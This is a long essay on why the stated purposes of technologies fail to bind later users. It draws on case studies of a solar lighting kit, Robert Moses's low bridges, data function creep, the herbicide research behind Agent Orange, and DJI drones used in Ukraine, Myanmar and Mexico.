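# When beneficial founding purposes fail to constrain how AI technologies are used

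## How a purpose might bind later users

People who create a technology often begin by stating its founding purpose, the good it is meant to do. Others then buy it, copy it or build on it, and some of these downstream users want it for something quite different. Makers of farm drones, officials who set up fingerprint databases and AI companies have all faced this problem. Many creators prepare for it with a restraint, meaning anything intended to keep later use within the founding purpose. How could a restraint bind someone the creators never meet?

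A solar lighting kit is a small example. A government agency wanted it to promote new energy sources, bring electric light to poor countries and help the French solar-cell industry find a market. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich followed the kit to Africa and described it in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). The designers wanted the kit to work under all circumstances, so they connected its panel, battery and lamp with wires of fixed length and non-standard plugs. They left out a separate switch because it would have given users a way into the circuit. The contractor who installed the kit forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year. A regulator cut the current whenever the battery ran low. In French Polynesia, where solar systems had the same kind of regulator, customers kept telephoning the electrician in the evening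 because the current had gone off while they were watching television. The electrician grew tired of this and used a fuse to bypass the regulator.

### Mission, terms and design

The agency's aim, the contractor's ban, and the plugs with their regulator are different kinds of restraint, and each would have to reach the user in a different way.

A mission states what an organisation or project is for. If it binds anyone, it binds the people inside, meaning the staff, the board and their successors. It affects downstream users only through what those people decide to build, whom they agree to supply and when they refuse. In the case of the kit, very little of the mission reached users, because the designers had to satisfy the donating agency and the recipient government, neither of which would use the lamp.

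Terms are text supplied with the technology, such as a licence, a contract or an instruction sheet. The user accepts or at least receives them, and the creator can then object to a breach. This works only if someone notices the breach, someone has the right to object, and a court or supplier is willing to act. How much licence law helps the makers of AI models is a separate question. A statute works similarly, except that the state writes it and it applies whether or not the user agreed to it.

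A design choice can constrain users who have never heard of its purpose, and no judge has to enforce it. For example, a plug may not fit or the current may stop. Design therefore appeals to people who distrust promises. But people with the skill, the tools and a good enough reason can get round it, as one annoyed electrician did.

Creators usually combine the three. The odd plugs helped enforce the contractor's ban on local repairs, which would have been hard to police in a distant village. A competent repairer might have seen the plugs alone as a mere nuisance, but the ban came with the explanation that someone used to alternating current might connect the direct-current panel the wrong way round and damage it.

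### What designers assume and what users see

In Akrich's terms, the designers had built a script into the technology. She argued that designers make guesses about the people who will use an object, including their tastes, skills and motives, and about the world they live in. The script is the result of building those guesses into the object. Like a film script, it sets out a scene and the parts to be played in it. A two-handled hoe from Angola presupposes a woman with a child on her back, and a labourer's stake that only two people can drive in presupposes a pair.

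Users may reject the role a designer writes for them or invent their own, so Akrich insisted that an analyst must go back and forth between the user the designer imagined and the actual user. The lighting kit was designed for a docile user who would leave everything alone. It also had no role for the local electrician or shopkeeper, although no one had set out to exclude them. The designers had engineering reasons for each choice. Direct current was cheaper, because a transformer would have used up much of the available power, and longer wires would have lowered performance. A design can therefore restrain people its makers never thought about and still fail to constrain the users they had in mind.

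Design can also make a use possible. In rural Senegal, an administration gave small generators to village youth groups, which lent them to members and rented them to other villagers. Akrich traced the renting to the fuel tank. Because fuel is a separate and visible cost, the owner can pay for the machine and the borrower for running it, with little left to negotiate. With a solar panel, all the costs come at the start and the current is the same whoever is using it, so the owner and borrower have no running cost to divide.

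A script comes from the designer, but the groups who take up the object may see it quite differently. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, called this interpretive flexibility and illustrated it with the high-wheeled bicycle of the late nineteenth century. Young athletic men saw the bicycle as fast and manly, while women and older men saw it as dangerous, since a stone on the road could stop the big front wheel and throw the rider over the handlebar.

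Pinch and Bijker wanted to show not only that an object means different things to different people, but that each reading leads to a different object. On a bicycle whose pedals turn the front wheel directly, a larger wheel goes faster at the same pedaling rate, so builders who wanted speed made the wheel bigger, up to the 56 inches of the Rudge Ordinary of 1892. Builders who wanted safety lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back, which produced machines such as Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the high-wheeler had always been two machines, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine", each with its own descendants.

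A founding purpose reflects the creators' interpretation of a technology. Later users who interpret it differently may not think they are misusing it. They may also build the next version to suit themselves, and the original restraint would then have no effect. The bicycle example shows how repurposing (putting a technology to a use its creators did not intend) can happen without anyone setting out to break a rule. It does not show that restraints must fail in this way, because nobody had tried to impose one on cyclists.

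### The bridges of Long Island

The best-known argument that design can bind later users, against the view that they can reinterpret everything, is Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in 1980. Winner, a political theorist, held that people can settle political questions by building things, and that the settlement lasts as long as the thing does. The essay's most famous example is a group of some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, east of New York City. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's road and park building from the 1920s on, had them built low to keep buses off the parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, would then have trouble reaching the beaches, above all Jones Beach. The purpose was hardly beneficial, but if the story is true, it is a clear example of a purpose that continued to constrain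 later users because it was built into a physical structure.

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges, a German sociologist of technology, checked it in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) and found that Caro's account rested on two conversations, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with a regional planner, Lee Koppelman, who was recalling something he had noticed from his car. Joerges also argued that Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, because parkways across the United States were routinely closed to buses and trucks. The only exception he knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Raising the bridges would therefore have cost a good deal and achieved nothing. He added that people could reach the shore without the parkways, since a railway had served Long Island since 1877 and a dense network of ordinary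 roads ran beside and across the parkways.

The correction also needs some qualification. The planning historian Thomas Campanella, who wrote *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017), compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that the Southern State's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that the eastbound clearances averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and that four bridges were below eight feet. Since buses were banned on all the early parkways, the ban cannot explain why the Southern State's bridges were lower than the others.

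Campanella's measurements make Caro's story about Moses's intentions more likely than Joerges allowed, but they give much less support to Winner's claim about effects. Whatever Moses intended, Joerges was right that a traveller without a car could still take the train or a slower road. Shapiro also told Caro that buses needed a permit to enter the state parks and that Black groups found permits very hard to get. A permit office can turn away a bus even if it arrived by a legal road. This fits Joerges's conclusion that the power people find in built things lies mostly in who holds the right to use them and to grant or refuse that use, and only rarely in their shape.

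A founding purpose mostly does not bind later users, but a technology's physical shape can constrain them to some extent. Shapiro explained that Robert Moses preferred to build restrictions into bridges rather than rely on laws, because a legislature can change its mind: "You can't change a bridge after it's up." Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, a study of the law behind American urban highways, quotes that remark alongside an accident in April 2018, when a bus carrying students home from their spring holiday hit an overpass on the Southern State Parkway. Six passengers were seriously injured and 37 had lesser injuries. The police said the driver evidently did not know about the parkways and their ban on commercial vehicles. The bridge stopped the bus anyway, nearly a century after Moses planned the road and regardless of whether anyone still wanted the restriction.

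### Function creep

Unlike a bridge, a database or a piece of software can be put to a new use without physical changes. The gradual extension of a system or its data beyond its original purpose is usually called function creep. For example, a company installs a system to control who enters its premises, then uses the records to track attendance, and then uses the system to check whether workers are wearing face masks. Police have also used data gathered for Covid contact tracing.

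Koops (2021) noticed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept. The Dutch legal scholar defined function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Under this definition, the system must have a proper activity to depart from, and the change must transform the system, which rules out minor updates. The change must also be hard to perceive while it is happening. Because each step looks like a small continuation of the one before, people have no moment at which to object, which gives them grounds to contest the change afterwards. The term criticises a change as well as describing it, and Koops thinks the criticism is useful because it forces a debate about a change in kind that had passed for a change in degree.

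European data protection law addresses the same problem with a rule called purpose limitation. An organisation that collects personal data for one specified purpose may not process it for an incompatible one. Some lawyers want to build this rule into software. Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, for example, proposed that predictive systems used by the police should pause when a use looks incompatible until a person approves it.

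Arif Kornweitz thinks this approach starts from a mistake. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an entry in the AI Lexicon of the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, Kornweitz argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate. Developers build face recognition and similar systems for others to repurpose, and that openness is a large part of what they sell. Calling each new use an exception suggests that someone had control over the system and briefly lost it. The legal rule of purpose limitation also has gaps, since police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override it in the name of security. And a system that pauses for human clearance may hurt the people it is supposed to protect, if they can't get their papers until the processing finishes.

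Kornweitz's main case is the World Food Programme, the United Nations agency that delivers food aid. The agency kept biometric data on recipients in a database called SCOPE. It then announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics company with ties to the intelligence services, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The agency said Palantir had no access to the personal data in SCOPE, but the workers were in danger because people could imagine the data being used this way.

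By Koops's definition this is not function creep, since the system's activity had not changed, and Kornweitz has to stretch the term to include it. A handful of examples also cannot support the claim that creep is the rule for "any" algorithmic system. A system cannot creep into using data that it never collected, so some designs leave far less room for creep than others. But for general-purpose software the objection seems right on the main point. If a system can do many things from the day it ships, it makes more sense to ask who may direct it to do what than to wait for its function to change. Joerges reached a similar conclusion about the bridges. The Syrian episode also shows that a restraint which outsiders cannot check may fail to protect people even while it holds.

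### Four questions

To compare a lighting kit with a parkway, or a research chemical with an AI contract, one needs the same few facts about each:

1. What was the restraint? It may have been a mission, a term, a design choice or some mixture, and sometimes there turns out to have been only a hope.
2. Who could lift it?
3. Who could see a breach?
4. What did a breach cost the user?

Restraints that look equally firm on paper often differ in who can remove them. The people bound by a mission can usually rewrite it. A contract term lasts until the parties agree to drop it, which gives a large customer some leverage, and a statute lasts until the legislature changes it. A regulator built into a solar kit lasts until someone uses a fuse to bypass it.

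Akrich illustrates the third with an example from the Ivory Coast. In Abobo, a poor suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 electricity subscribers, the ratio of energy billed to energy sent out fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year. The power company could tell from this that people were tapping the network or that its own staff were corrupt, but not which household or employee was responsible, so it sent in inspectors. A solar kit on a remote island is not connected to any such network, and a supplier who never visits cannot learn about the fuse.

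The consequences of a breach range from none to a wrecked bus. With the regulator in place, a household that used too much current lost its supply at once and had to wait for the battery to recharge. A user who breaches a written term faces consequences only if someone with the right to complain finds out and decides that complaining is worth the trouble. That person may have reasons not to, especially when the user is also a valued customer.

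### Why failures are easier to find

Akrich did not see the importance of the non-standard plugs until she reached Africa and watched people struggle with them. She concluded that researchers studying how objects shape their users should look for places where the two do not fit. If the users had been as docile as the designers intended, she wrote, she would not have noticed how many instructions the kit contained. Bijker and Law open the same volume with the Nimitz Highway in Oakland, part of which collapsed in the earthquake of October 1989. Two of the contributors had driven along it the day before and given its construction no thought. It became widely known only after the collapse that engineers had worried about the concrete pillars and that officials had put off strengthening them for lack of money.

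Restraints, too, go unnoticed until they fail. A failure may lead to a lawsuit, a leaked contract or an angry former employee, any of which can give a journalist a story. Usually no one records it when a customer reads the terms and goes elsewhere, or when a manager quietly declines a sale. Well-told stories also spread further. By 1998 Joerges could find 151 journal citations of Winner's essay and the book that reprinted it, and he attributed much of the success of the bridge story to how well it was told.

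For these reasons, ten well-documented cases, most of them known because something went wrong, cannot establish a failure rate. They can show how a restraint failed, and occasionally why one held. The true rate is not necessarily lower than these cases suggest, because an undetected breach leaves as little evidence as a restraint that held.

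## Plant growth research and Agent Orange

In 1942 and 1943, Arthur Galston was a graduate student of botany at the University of Illinois, where farmers struggled with soybeans because the plants flowered too late to set pods before the frost. He found that a weak dose of a synthetic compound, 2,3,5-triiodobenzoic acid (TIBA), made them flower sooner. A strong dose made them shed their leaves and buds and die, according to Chou's *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, a biography in the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Galston then left to work on rubber plants and to serve in the navy. He sold nothing, so he had no customers on whom to impose terms, and a scientific finding, unlike a device, cannot be designed to make misuse harder. He wanted to improve a crop and could only hope that readers would share that purpose.

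Twenty years later, American aircraft were stripping the forests of South Vietnam with the herbicide Agent Orange. Many accounts trace it to Galston's soybean research, but most of that story is wrong. Chou writes that the dissertation led others to develop the herbicide. Pearce (2008), in *Arthur Galston, Agent Orange Researcher, Is Dead at 88*, quotes no document but reports a Yale colleague's statement that others had used Galston's findings. *The Economist*'s obituary called the spray a "potentised strain of his discovery". If these accounts were right, Agent Orange would be one of the clearest examples of a good purpose failing to constrain later use.

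### Who found the ingredients

Agent Orange was an equal mixture of two other compounds, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. Both came out of research on plant hormones, the substances that carry growth signals from one part of a plant to another. By 1934 physiologists had seen that the best-known plant hormone, indoleacetic acid, promotes growth at low concentrations and inhibits it at high ones. The idea that too much of a growth stimulant does harm was therefore at least eight years old when Galston saw his plants lose their leaves.

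*Connections* (Butler, 2005), a history of the science behind Agent Orange, describes the work that followed. William Templeman of the British company ICI was looking for a cheaper, longer-lasting substitute for the natural hormone, and a patent application for 2,4-D followed in April 1941. That same year Robert Pokorny, an American chemist, published short descriptions of how to make 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, one after the other, in an open journal. In early 1941 Ezra Kraus, who chaired the botany department at the University of Chicago, suggested to two former students that growth substances might kill weeds at high doses.

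*In the beginning* (Troyer, 2001) credits four groups in two countries with independently discovering the new herbicides: Templeman's, Kraus's, one at the Rothamsted research station in England, and Franklin Jones's at the American Chemical Paint Company. Galston is not among them. His journal article on the soybeans came out in 1947, when gardeners could already buy 2,4-D.

Even *Inventing Ecocide* (Zierler, 2008), a dissertation based partly on interviews with Galston, is inconsistent about the importance of his TIBA finding. Zierler calls it "instrumental" in a footnote, but in the chapter on the chemistry he presents TIBA as just one more compound that turned up at about the same time.

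One part of the popular story is harder to dismiss. Chou reports that two senior plant physiologists from Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, told Galston that his dissertation had led them to investigate 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. This can't explain how the army chose those compounds, because Detrick had ranked them as the most effective by late 1945 and Kraus had been working on 2,4-D since the start of the war. But the dissertation may have influenced later work on defoliation. Wartime work at Detrick was mostly about killing crops, and a chemical that made a plant drop its leaves would have interested people who later wanted to strip trees. Peterson (2004), in *Arthur W. Galston*, gives a similar account, in which TIBA, a different chemical from the herbicides, served as a model. The evidence supports little more than this, and the herbicides would very probably have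 existed without Galston.

### The military part

The weedkillers began as farm research, but within months Kraus, one of their discoverers, proposed using them as a weapon. He wrote a paper dated 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, and presented it in February to a secret committee on biological warfare. He suggested spraying rice fields to destroy Japan's staple food, and forests to reveal hidden depots. Rasmussen (2001), in *Plant Hormones in War and Peace*, argues that wartime events helped physiologists, who had seen hormones as growth stimulants, to see them as plant poisons.

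Kraus needed 2,4-D and asked Percy Zimmerman of the Boyce Thompson Institute for samples. William Boyce Thompson, a copper magnate who had seen mass starvation in Russia after the revolution, founded the institute in 1924 so that plant science could help feed a growing American population. Kraus did not tell Zimmerman what the samples were for, so Zimmerman had no chance to refuse. Zierler doubts that he would have refused so soon after Pearl Harbor, and is probably right. The institute thus supplied a project meant to starve people, though no one there had changed or violated its mission.

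From 1944 the army ran its own screening programme at Detrick. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994) reports that the classified research covered nearly 1,100 substances besides the two main ones. Test aircraft sprayed the Florida Everglades as a stand-in for Pacific islands, but the war ended before anyone used the herbicides in battle.

Only government secrecy limited the spread of this knowledge. British officials froze Templeman's patent until 1945, and Kraus became the American censor for papers on herbicides. This kept the research from the enemy and from other botanists while the army continued it. A discoverer who had kept quiet to prevent military use would have achieved little, because three other groups had the same result.

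British forces were the first to use the new herbicides in war, against crops and forest cover during the insurgency in Malaya in the early 1950s. The American programme nearly lapsed when Detrick's herbicide funding ended in fiscal year 1958 and its stocks went to the Department of Agriculture. Some months later the army asked for help clearing trees from an artillery range at Fort Drum, New York. Detrick staff retrieved some of the stock, sprayed four square miles from a helicopter in June 1959, and reported that the maples looked dead after about a month. In 1961 the Defense Department sent James Brown, who had directed the Fort Drum spraying, to test herbicides in Vietnam.

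### From sixteen miles of road

President Kennedy tried to limit the spraying. *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon* (Meselson, 2017), by a Harvard biologist who later campaigned against the spraying, reports that Kennedy approved a "selective and carefully controlled" programme in November 1961. Crops could be destroyed only after careful provision for resettlement and alternative food. When his departments proposed defoliating about 300 miles of roadside, he cut the distance to 16.

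These limits were all instructions from Washington, so Washington could relax them. In November 1962 officials let the ambassador and the commander in Saigon approve defoliation of limited areas, and in May 1963 they extended this authority to all defoliation. Crop missions at first needed the approval of two departments, but in July 1964 that authority also passed to Saigon. Koops's idea of function creep fits this well, since each step moved an existing power a little closer to the people who wanted to use it.

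Crews sprayed a total of about 73 million litres of herbicide over roughly 26,000 square kilometres, 15 percent of South Vietnam, and most of that area was sprayed more than once. Agent Orange made up about 63 percent of the herbicide. Most of the land was forest, and about a tenth was cropland. Manufacturers could not easily have withheld supplies. When military demand exceeded American production capacity, the government invoked the Defense Production Act in March 1967 to speed up deliveries.

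Kennedy's condition about food was meanwhile no longer being enforced. A 1968 review ordered by the American ambassador estimated that civilians had grown 90 percent of the crops destroyed in the previous year. Officials therefore knew of the breach, but the missions continued for more than two years after the review.

### Dioxin

Dioxin is an impurity that forms when 2,4,5-T is manufactured, particularly if the process runs too hot. Chemists can keep the level very low, but Zierler writes that producers ran the process hotter to fill the Pentagon's orders. In 1957 Karl Schulz, a dermatologist in Hamburg, had identified dioxin as the cause of a severe acne among chemical workers, partly by putting some on his own forearm, and he published in German. One German manufacturer used his finding to clean up its process, but Dow Chemical cut its dioxin level to under one part per million only after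 its own outbreak in Michigan in 1964. Publication did not bring this warning to the factories that needed it, just as it could not keep the hormone research away from the army.

The evidence on birth defects came from a study that the campaigners had not requested. Butler and Meselson both trace it to the National Cancer Institute, which hired Bionetics Research Laboratories in 1965 to test a range of pesticides. Bionetics gave 2,4,5-T to pregnant mice and rats and found frequent malformations and deaths among the young. Its report, dated August 1968, classed the compound as "probably dangerous". Yale Alumni Magazine's *A scientist turned ethicist* instead attributes the evidence to a Defense Department study made in response to Galston's charges.

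Dow blamed the impurity, and the sample did contain 27 parts per million of dioxin. In further tests, mice given 2,4,5-T with only about one part per million still bore malformed young. The question is less settled in people. Zierler wrote in 2008 that Vietnamese scientists were generally convinced that lingering dioxin had caused thousands of birth defects, while leading Western scientists had found no such link.

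### The campaign

Galston drew up a resolution against the spraying at a meeting of plant physiologists in August 1966, and it was sent to President Johnson as a petition. Matthew Meselson and John Edsall of Harvard were circulating a broader petition against chemical and biological warfare. *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the organisers first approached politically moderate scientists, expecting liberals to follow. By September 1966, 22 leading scientists had signed, including seven Nobel laureates, and the total reached about 5,000 by February 1967. Johnson seems to have ignored the petition.

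The Bionetics report changed US policy. In October 1969 Meselson and two colleagues took an advance copy to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser. DuBridge telephoned the deputy secretary of defense while Meselson was still in the room, and the White House announced limits on 2,4,5-T the same day. In April 1970, after the retests, the Pentagon cancelled all use of Agent Orange in Vietnam.

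Crop destruction continued with another chemical and ended only after scientists checked the army's claims in Vietnam. In August 1970 Meselson flew over a recently sprayed valley on a survey for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An officer said the terraced hillsides and large fields showed that the enemy was growing food there. Meselson and the physician John Constable compared their photographs with older air force pictures and the army's own handbook on the hill tribes, and found every part of the officer's explanation mistaken. According to later army figures, 17,000 civilians lived in the valley. Meselson and Constable sent their evidence to the ambassador and to General Abrams, the American commander, who recommended in December that crop destruction end. Nixon announced a phase-out on 26 December, and crews flew the last crop mission on 7 January 1971.

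Abrams may not have needed much persuading, since he had told Meselson in September, in cruder words, that he thought the herbicide programme was worthless. The scientists succeeded when the health evidence was strong and the commander in Vietnam saw little military value in the herbicides. It is hard to say whether they would have succeeded against a weapon that generals valued.

### The law afterwards

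The Nixon administration held that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the first use of chemical weapons, did not cover chemicals aimed at plants. Senators refused to approve the protocol on those terms. The deadlock lasted until April 1975, when President Ford issued Executive Order 11850. It renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation inside American bases and around their immediate perimeters. The order is national policy, and a later president could revoke it.

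The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 forbids its member states to damage one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. In 1992 its members confirmed that this includes herbicide use that upsets the ecological balance of a region. Even so, the convention might not have applied to the American spraying of South Vietnam, which helped inspire it, because South Vietnam was an ally whose president had encouraged the programme.

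### What a discoverer owes

Galston once believed that scientists could stay moral by avoiding projects with bad applications. He came to think that they also had to speak, write and testify about how others used their research. His own story illustrates this less well than he supposed, because his finding mattered so little to the weapon. Zimmerman's story is a stronger illustration, because he worked on crops at an institute founded to prevent hunger and the army still got samples.

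The usual reply is that people who discover general knowledge can neither foresee nor control its uses. An essay published by Science for Peace reports that other scientists made a similar argument, saying that society decides what to do with results and that it would be arrogant for researchers to claim that decision. Researchers with a troubled conscience can change fields, as a computer-vision researcher did decades later. The essay mentions colleagues and students who had moved for this reason, but does not accept that responsibility ends there.

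The reply is right about control, because once Pokorny's descriptions were in print, no one could attach conditions to their use. It is only half right about foresight, because Galston did not see the military use but Kraus saw it almost at once. Galston said in 2003 that any discovery is "morally neutral" and can serve constructive or destructive ends. HistoryNet, reviewing Zierler's later book, objects that science is never neutral because political and economic interests shape its questions. That is true of the screening at Detrick, but the interest behind Galston's question was agricultural, and that did not confine his findings to farming.

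The reply also depends on the assumption that responsibility comes from having made the discovery. Galston seems to have felt that it did, and he told Zierler that guilt over his student work probably drove him. But Meselson, who had discovered nothing about herbicides, did at least as much to stop their use. Both men had the training to judge the evidence and the standing to get a hearing. If that is the basis of the duty, it falls on many more people than the discoverer, and the doubts about Galston's part in Agent Orange do not weaken it.

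In a 1970 letter, printed in WTT as *California Botanist Defends 2,4,5-T*, a Californian plant physiologist called Galston a laboratory man and cited more than 20 years of safe and beneficial use, during which he had got the herbicide in his own eyes. His experience could not have shown whether the compound harmed a fetus.

Staying involved also takes a lot of time and works slowly. Meselson estimated that he spent at least a quarter of his time on chemical and biological weapons issues from 1963, and half from 1969 to 1971. Nearly 80 percent of the herbicide fell on Vietnam between 1966 and 1969, most of it after the first petitions went out.

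## Farm and camera drones in war

Galston had no product and no customers, so he could not attach conditions to his work. DJI, a drone maker in Shenzhen, China, is in a much stronger position. It picks its dealers, writes their contracts and controls the software in its aircraft. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, an American appeals court opinion, quotes testimony that DJI holds 90 percent of the global consumer market.

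DJI's founding purpose is civilian. DJI (2022) said that it makes its products "to improve people's lives and benefit the world" and that it has never designed one for military use. Soldiers, insurgents and drug cartels have flown its drones anyway.

### The purpose of the drones

DJI began developing crop-spraying drones in 2012 and set up a farm division three years later. By the end of 2025 farmers were using more than 600,000 of its farm drones in over 100 countries, according to DJI (2026), up from about 400,000 a year earlier (DJI, 2025). In China, farm drones of all makes treated more than 173 million hectares in 2024, a total that presumably counts a field again each time a drone sprays it. That figure comes from a white paper by DJI and the newspaper *Farmers' Daily*, cited in FreshPlaza's *China reports global growth in agricultural drone use*. DJI has an interest in reporting large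 numbers, but farming is clearly a real use of its drones.

The Agras T50, one of DJI's larger sprayers, carries 40 kilograms of liquid and treats up to 21 hectares an hour. DJI advertises its stability under load, and armies also want drones that can lift heavy loads and hold steady. Trucks can no longer reach the front in parts of eastern Ukraine, and a Ukrainian quoted in CEPA's *Frontline drones doing the infantry's heavy lifting* called heavy drones the only viable way to resupply troops within ten kilometres of the front. Those drones are heavy bombers, not DJI sprayers, but they do the same kind of lifting.

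DJI's camera drones can lift very little. The folding Mavic, the model soldiers request most, can carry about 100 grams, so its military value lies mainly in its camera. Stewart and Woods (2023) explain in *Russia's Quadcopter Express*, a report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that a soldier can throw the drone into the air, steer it with something like a game controller and watch the enemy from a safe distance. The drone is also cheap enough to lose. Its automatic return, which brings it home when it loses contact with its controller or its battery runs low, is as useful to soldiers as to civilian photographers.

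DJI could not have removed any of these features without spoiling the drones for the people it wanted to serve. It could therefore only restrict who bought the drones, where they could fly or whether pilots could stay anonymous, and it tried all three.

### Ukraine, Myanmar and Mexico

When Russian tanks advanced on Kyiv in February 2022, Ukrainian operators used camera drones to direct artillery at them. Greenwood, a researcher who collects evidence of drone use in the war, told NPR (2023) about more than 1,000 cases from its first year, mostly from social media videos. Greenwood could identify the type of drone in half of the cases, and more than half of those involved DJI products. Both sides used DJI drones, which appeared in at least a quarter of all the cases, though the sample depends on what people chose to post.

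The evidence on farm sprayers is weaker. Militarnyi's *Russians use agricultural drones for delivery on the Dnipro River* describes large Russian cargo drones that were probably developed from Chinese and Russian farm models. *Russia forms units of agricultural drones to mirror Ukrainian tactics*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, traces Ukraine's Vampire, a heavy combat drone in use since late 2023, to a farming design. Neither article identifies a DJI sprayer.

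Much of the fighting now involves aircraft that DJI never sold. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, credits drones with nearly 85 percent of the enemy targets destroyed at the front and 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Those figures cover every kind of drone, including purpose-built weapons and drones that workshops assemble from parts, so they do not measure DJI's share. Ukrainian firms are also trying to replace the Mavic. *Mavic vs Slavic* (Stanovych, 2026) reports on a reconnaissance quadcopter that Vyriy Industries developed as an alternative to Chinese models.

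Myanmar's army was using drones as early as 2014. After it seized power in 2021, the rebels began using them too, because they had no aircraft. They converted camera drones and farm drones, and later learned to assemble their own from commercial parts. *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups since December 2021, at over 600 locations. The army's first reported drone strike was in 2020, but its drone operations did not advance much until 2024. It has carried out more than 570 drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. Its drones include DJI's Mavic series. ACLED treats several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and counts strikes during a battle as part of the battle, so the true numbers are higher. The counts also do not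 separate converted sprayers from camera drones or home-built drones.

Mexican cartels smuggled drugs with commercial drones before using them for attacks, which they have done since at least 2017. Ball's *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* reports 260 documented attacks in 2023 and lists two DJI camera drones, the Mavic and the larger Matrice, among the models used.

### Rules for dealers and refusal of service

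DJI's oldest restraint is its rules about whom it will do business with. In its 2022 statement, DJI repeated that it does not sell for military use, opposes attaching weapons to its drones and refuses to modify them for armies. Distributors and resellers promise not to sell to customers who "clearly plan" a military use, and DJI can drop any that break the promise.

The rule depends on what a dealer knows about a buyer, but buyers don't have to explain their plans, so a volunteer buying for an army may look just like a hobbyist. In the first weeks of the war, volunteers raised money for small DJI drones and delivered them to Ukrainian forces by hand, according to DroneXL's *DJI responds to allegations of drone maker's role in Ukraine-Russia war*. Russian volunteers asked for Mavics on Telegram, and the television presenter Vladimir Solovyov helped hold a telethon to buy more than 100 quadcopters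 for fighters in the Donbas.

DJI also withholds repairs and technical support from drones it has identified as military. This works only if DJI learns who is flying the drone and the owner wants it repaired. Stewart and Woods note that jamming, shellfire and cold destroy front-line quadcopters so quickly that units replace them constantly, so few soldiers would miss the repair service. Parts could also come from other suppliers. In 2023 a department of the Russian presidential administration was still inviting bids to supply them.

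Critics doubt that DJI's purpose is as firmly civilian as the company claims. In October 2022, after the Pentagon had put it on a list of "Chinese military companies", DJI replied that it was the only drone company to clearly denounce and actively discourage military use. *Surveillance Tech Series* (Setiwaldi, 2024), a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, links DJI to human rights abuses in Xinjiang, China, and counts police and military forces among its users. A company can oppose armed drones and still sell cameras to the police, but such sales make its promise to avoid harm much narrower than it sounds.

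DJI sued over its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In September 2025 the district judge, Paul Friedman, wrote that whether DJI's policies prohibit military use "is irrelevant", since a ban does not change what the technology can do, as quoted in Engadget's *DJI loses lawsuit over Pentagon's 'Chinese military company' list*. On 14 August 2026 the appeals court reversed his finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of that point, and Friedman had filled the gap with his own reasons. The appeals court upheld a separate finding that DJI receives state assistance and did not decide how much a company's policies should count. DJI was still on the list that the Pentagon published in June 2026.

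### The sales halt

On 26 April 2022 DJI temporarily suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations, Magill (2022) reported in *DJI in Russia and Ukraine*. DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg said the company was making a statement about its principles, not about any country. DJI was also under commercial pressure. A month earlier MediaMarkt, Europe's largest electronics retailer, had taken DJI products off its shelves, according to Gordon (2022) in *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*. DJI blamed that on a coordinated campaign of false messages.

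A halt of this kind binds the maker and the dealers who obey it, but not a wholesaler in a third country who already has the stock, or later buyers. Small quadcopters were also generally not subject to export controls, so customs officers had no reason to stop them. Stewart and Woods found that small Moscow firms with no record of importing quadcopters began buying them in bulk after the invasion, and that most of the imports were DJI models. The drones came through Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which is in a customs union with Russia. One supplier shipped more than $2.9 million of DJI products to Russia after February 2022.

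Resale may not explain how all the drones reached Russia. Stewart and Woods also report that a Russian company seems to have obtained quadcopters from a DJI affiliate for much of 2022. In March 2023, when asked about such shipments, DJI said it had found no direct sales to Russia since April 2022 and would look into other sellers. Its spokesman told reporters that "we cannot influence how all our products are being used" after they leave the company's control, according to DroneXL (2023).

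Ukraine also got around the halt. In March 2023, its government bought 300 Mavic 3T drones and sent them to the eastern front within days (DroneDJ, *Ukraine sends 300 DJI Mavic 3T drones to battle Russians*, 2023). The halt may have added cost and delay, but Ukraine could still find a supplier.

Ukrainians later complained that supply had become one-sided. "Chinese Mavic is open for Russians but is closed for Ukrainians," President Zelensky said in May 2025, as quoted in Kyiv Independent's *China cuts drone sales to Ukraine, West but continues supplying Russia*. European officials also reported that China had cut shipments of some components to Western buyers while sending more to Russia, an accusation Beijing rejected, according to Mazurenko (2025) in *Bloomberg*. These complaints concern Chinese exports in general. DJI's own halt applied to both Russia and Ukraine, and evidence of resale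 shows that its drones still reached both countries.

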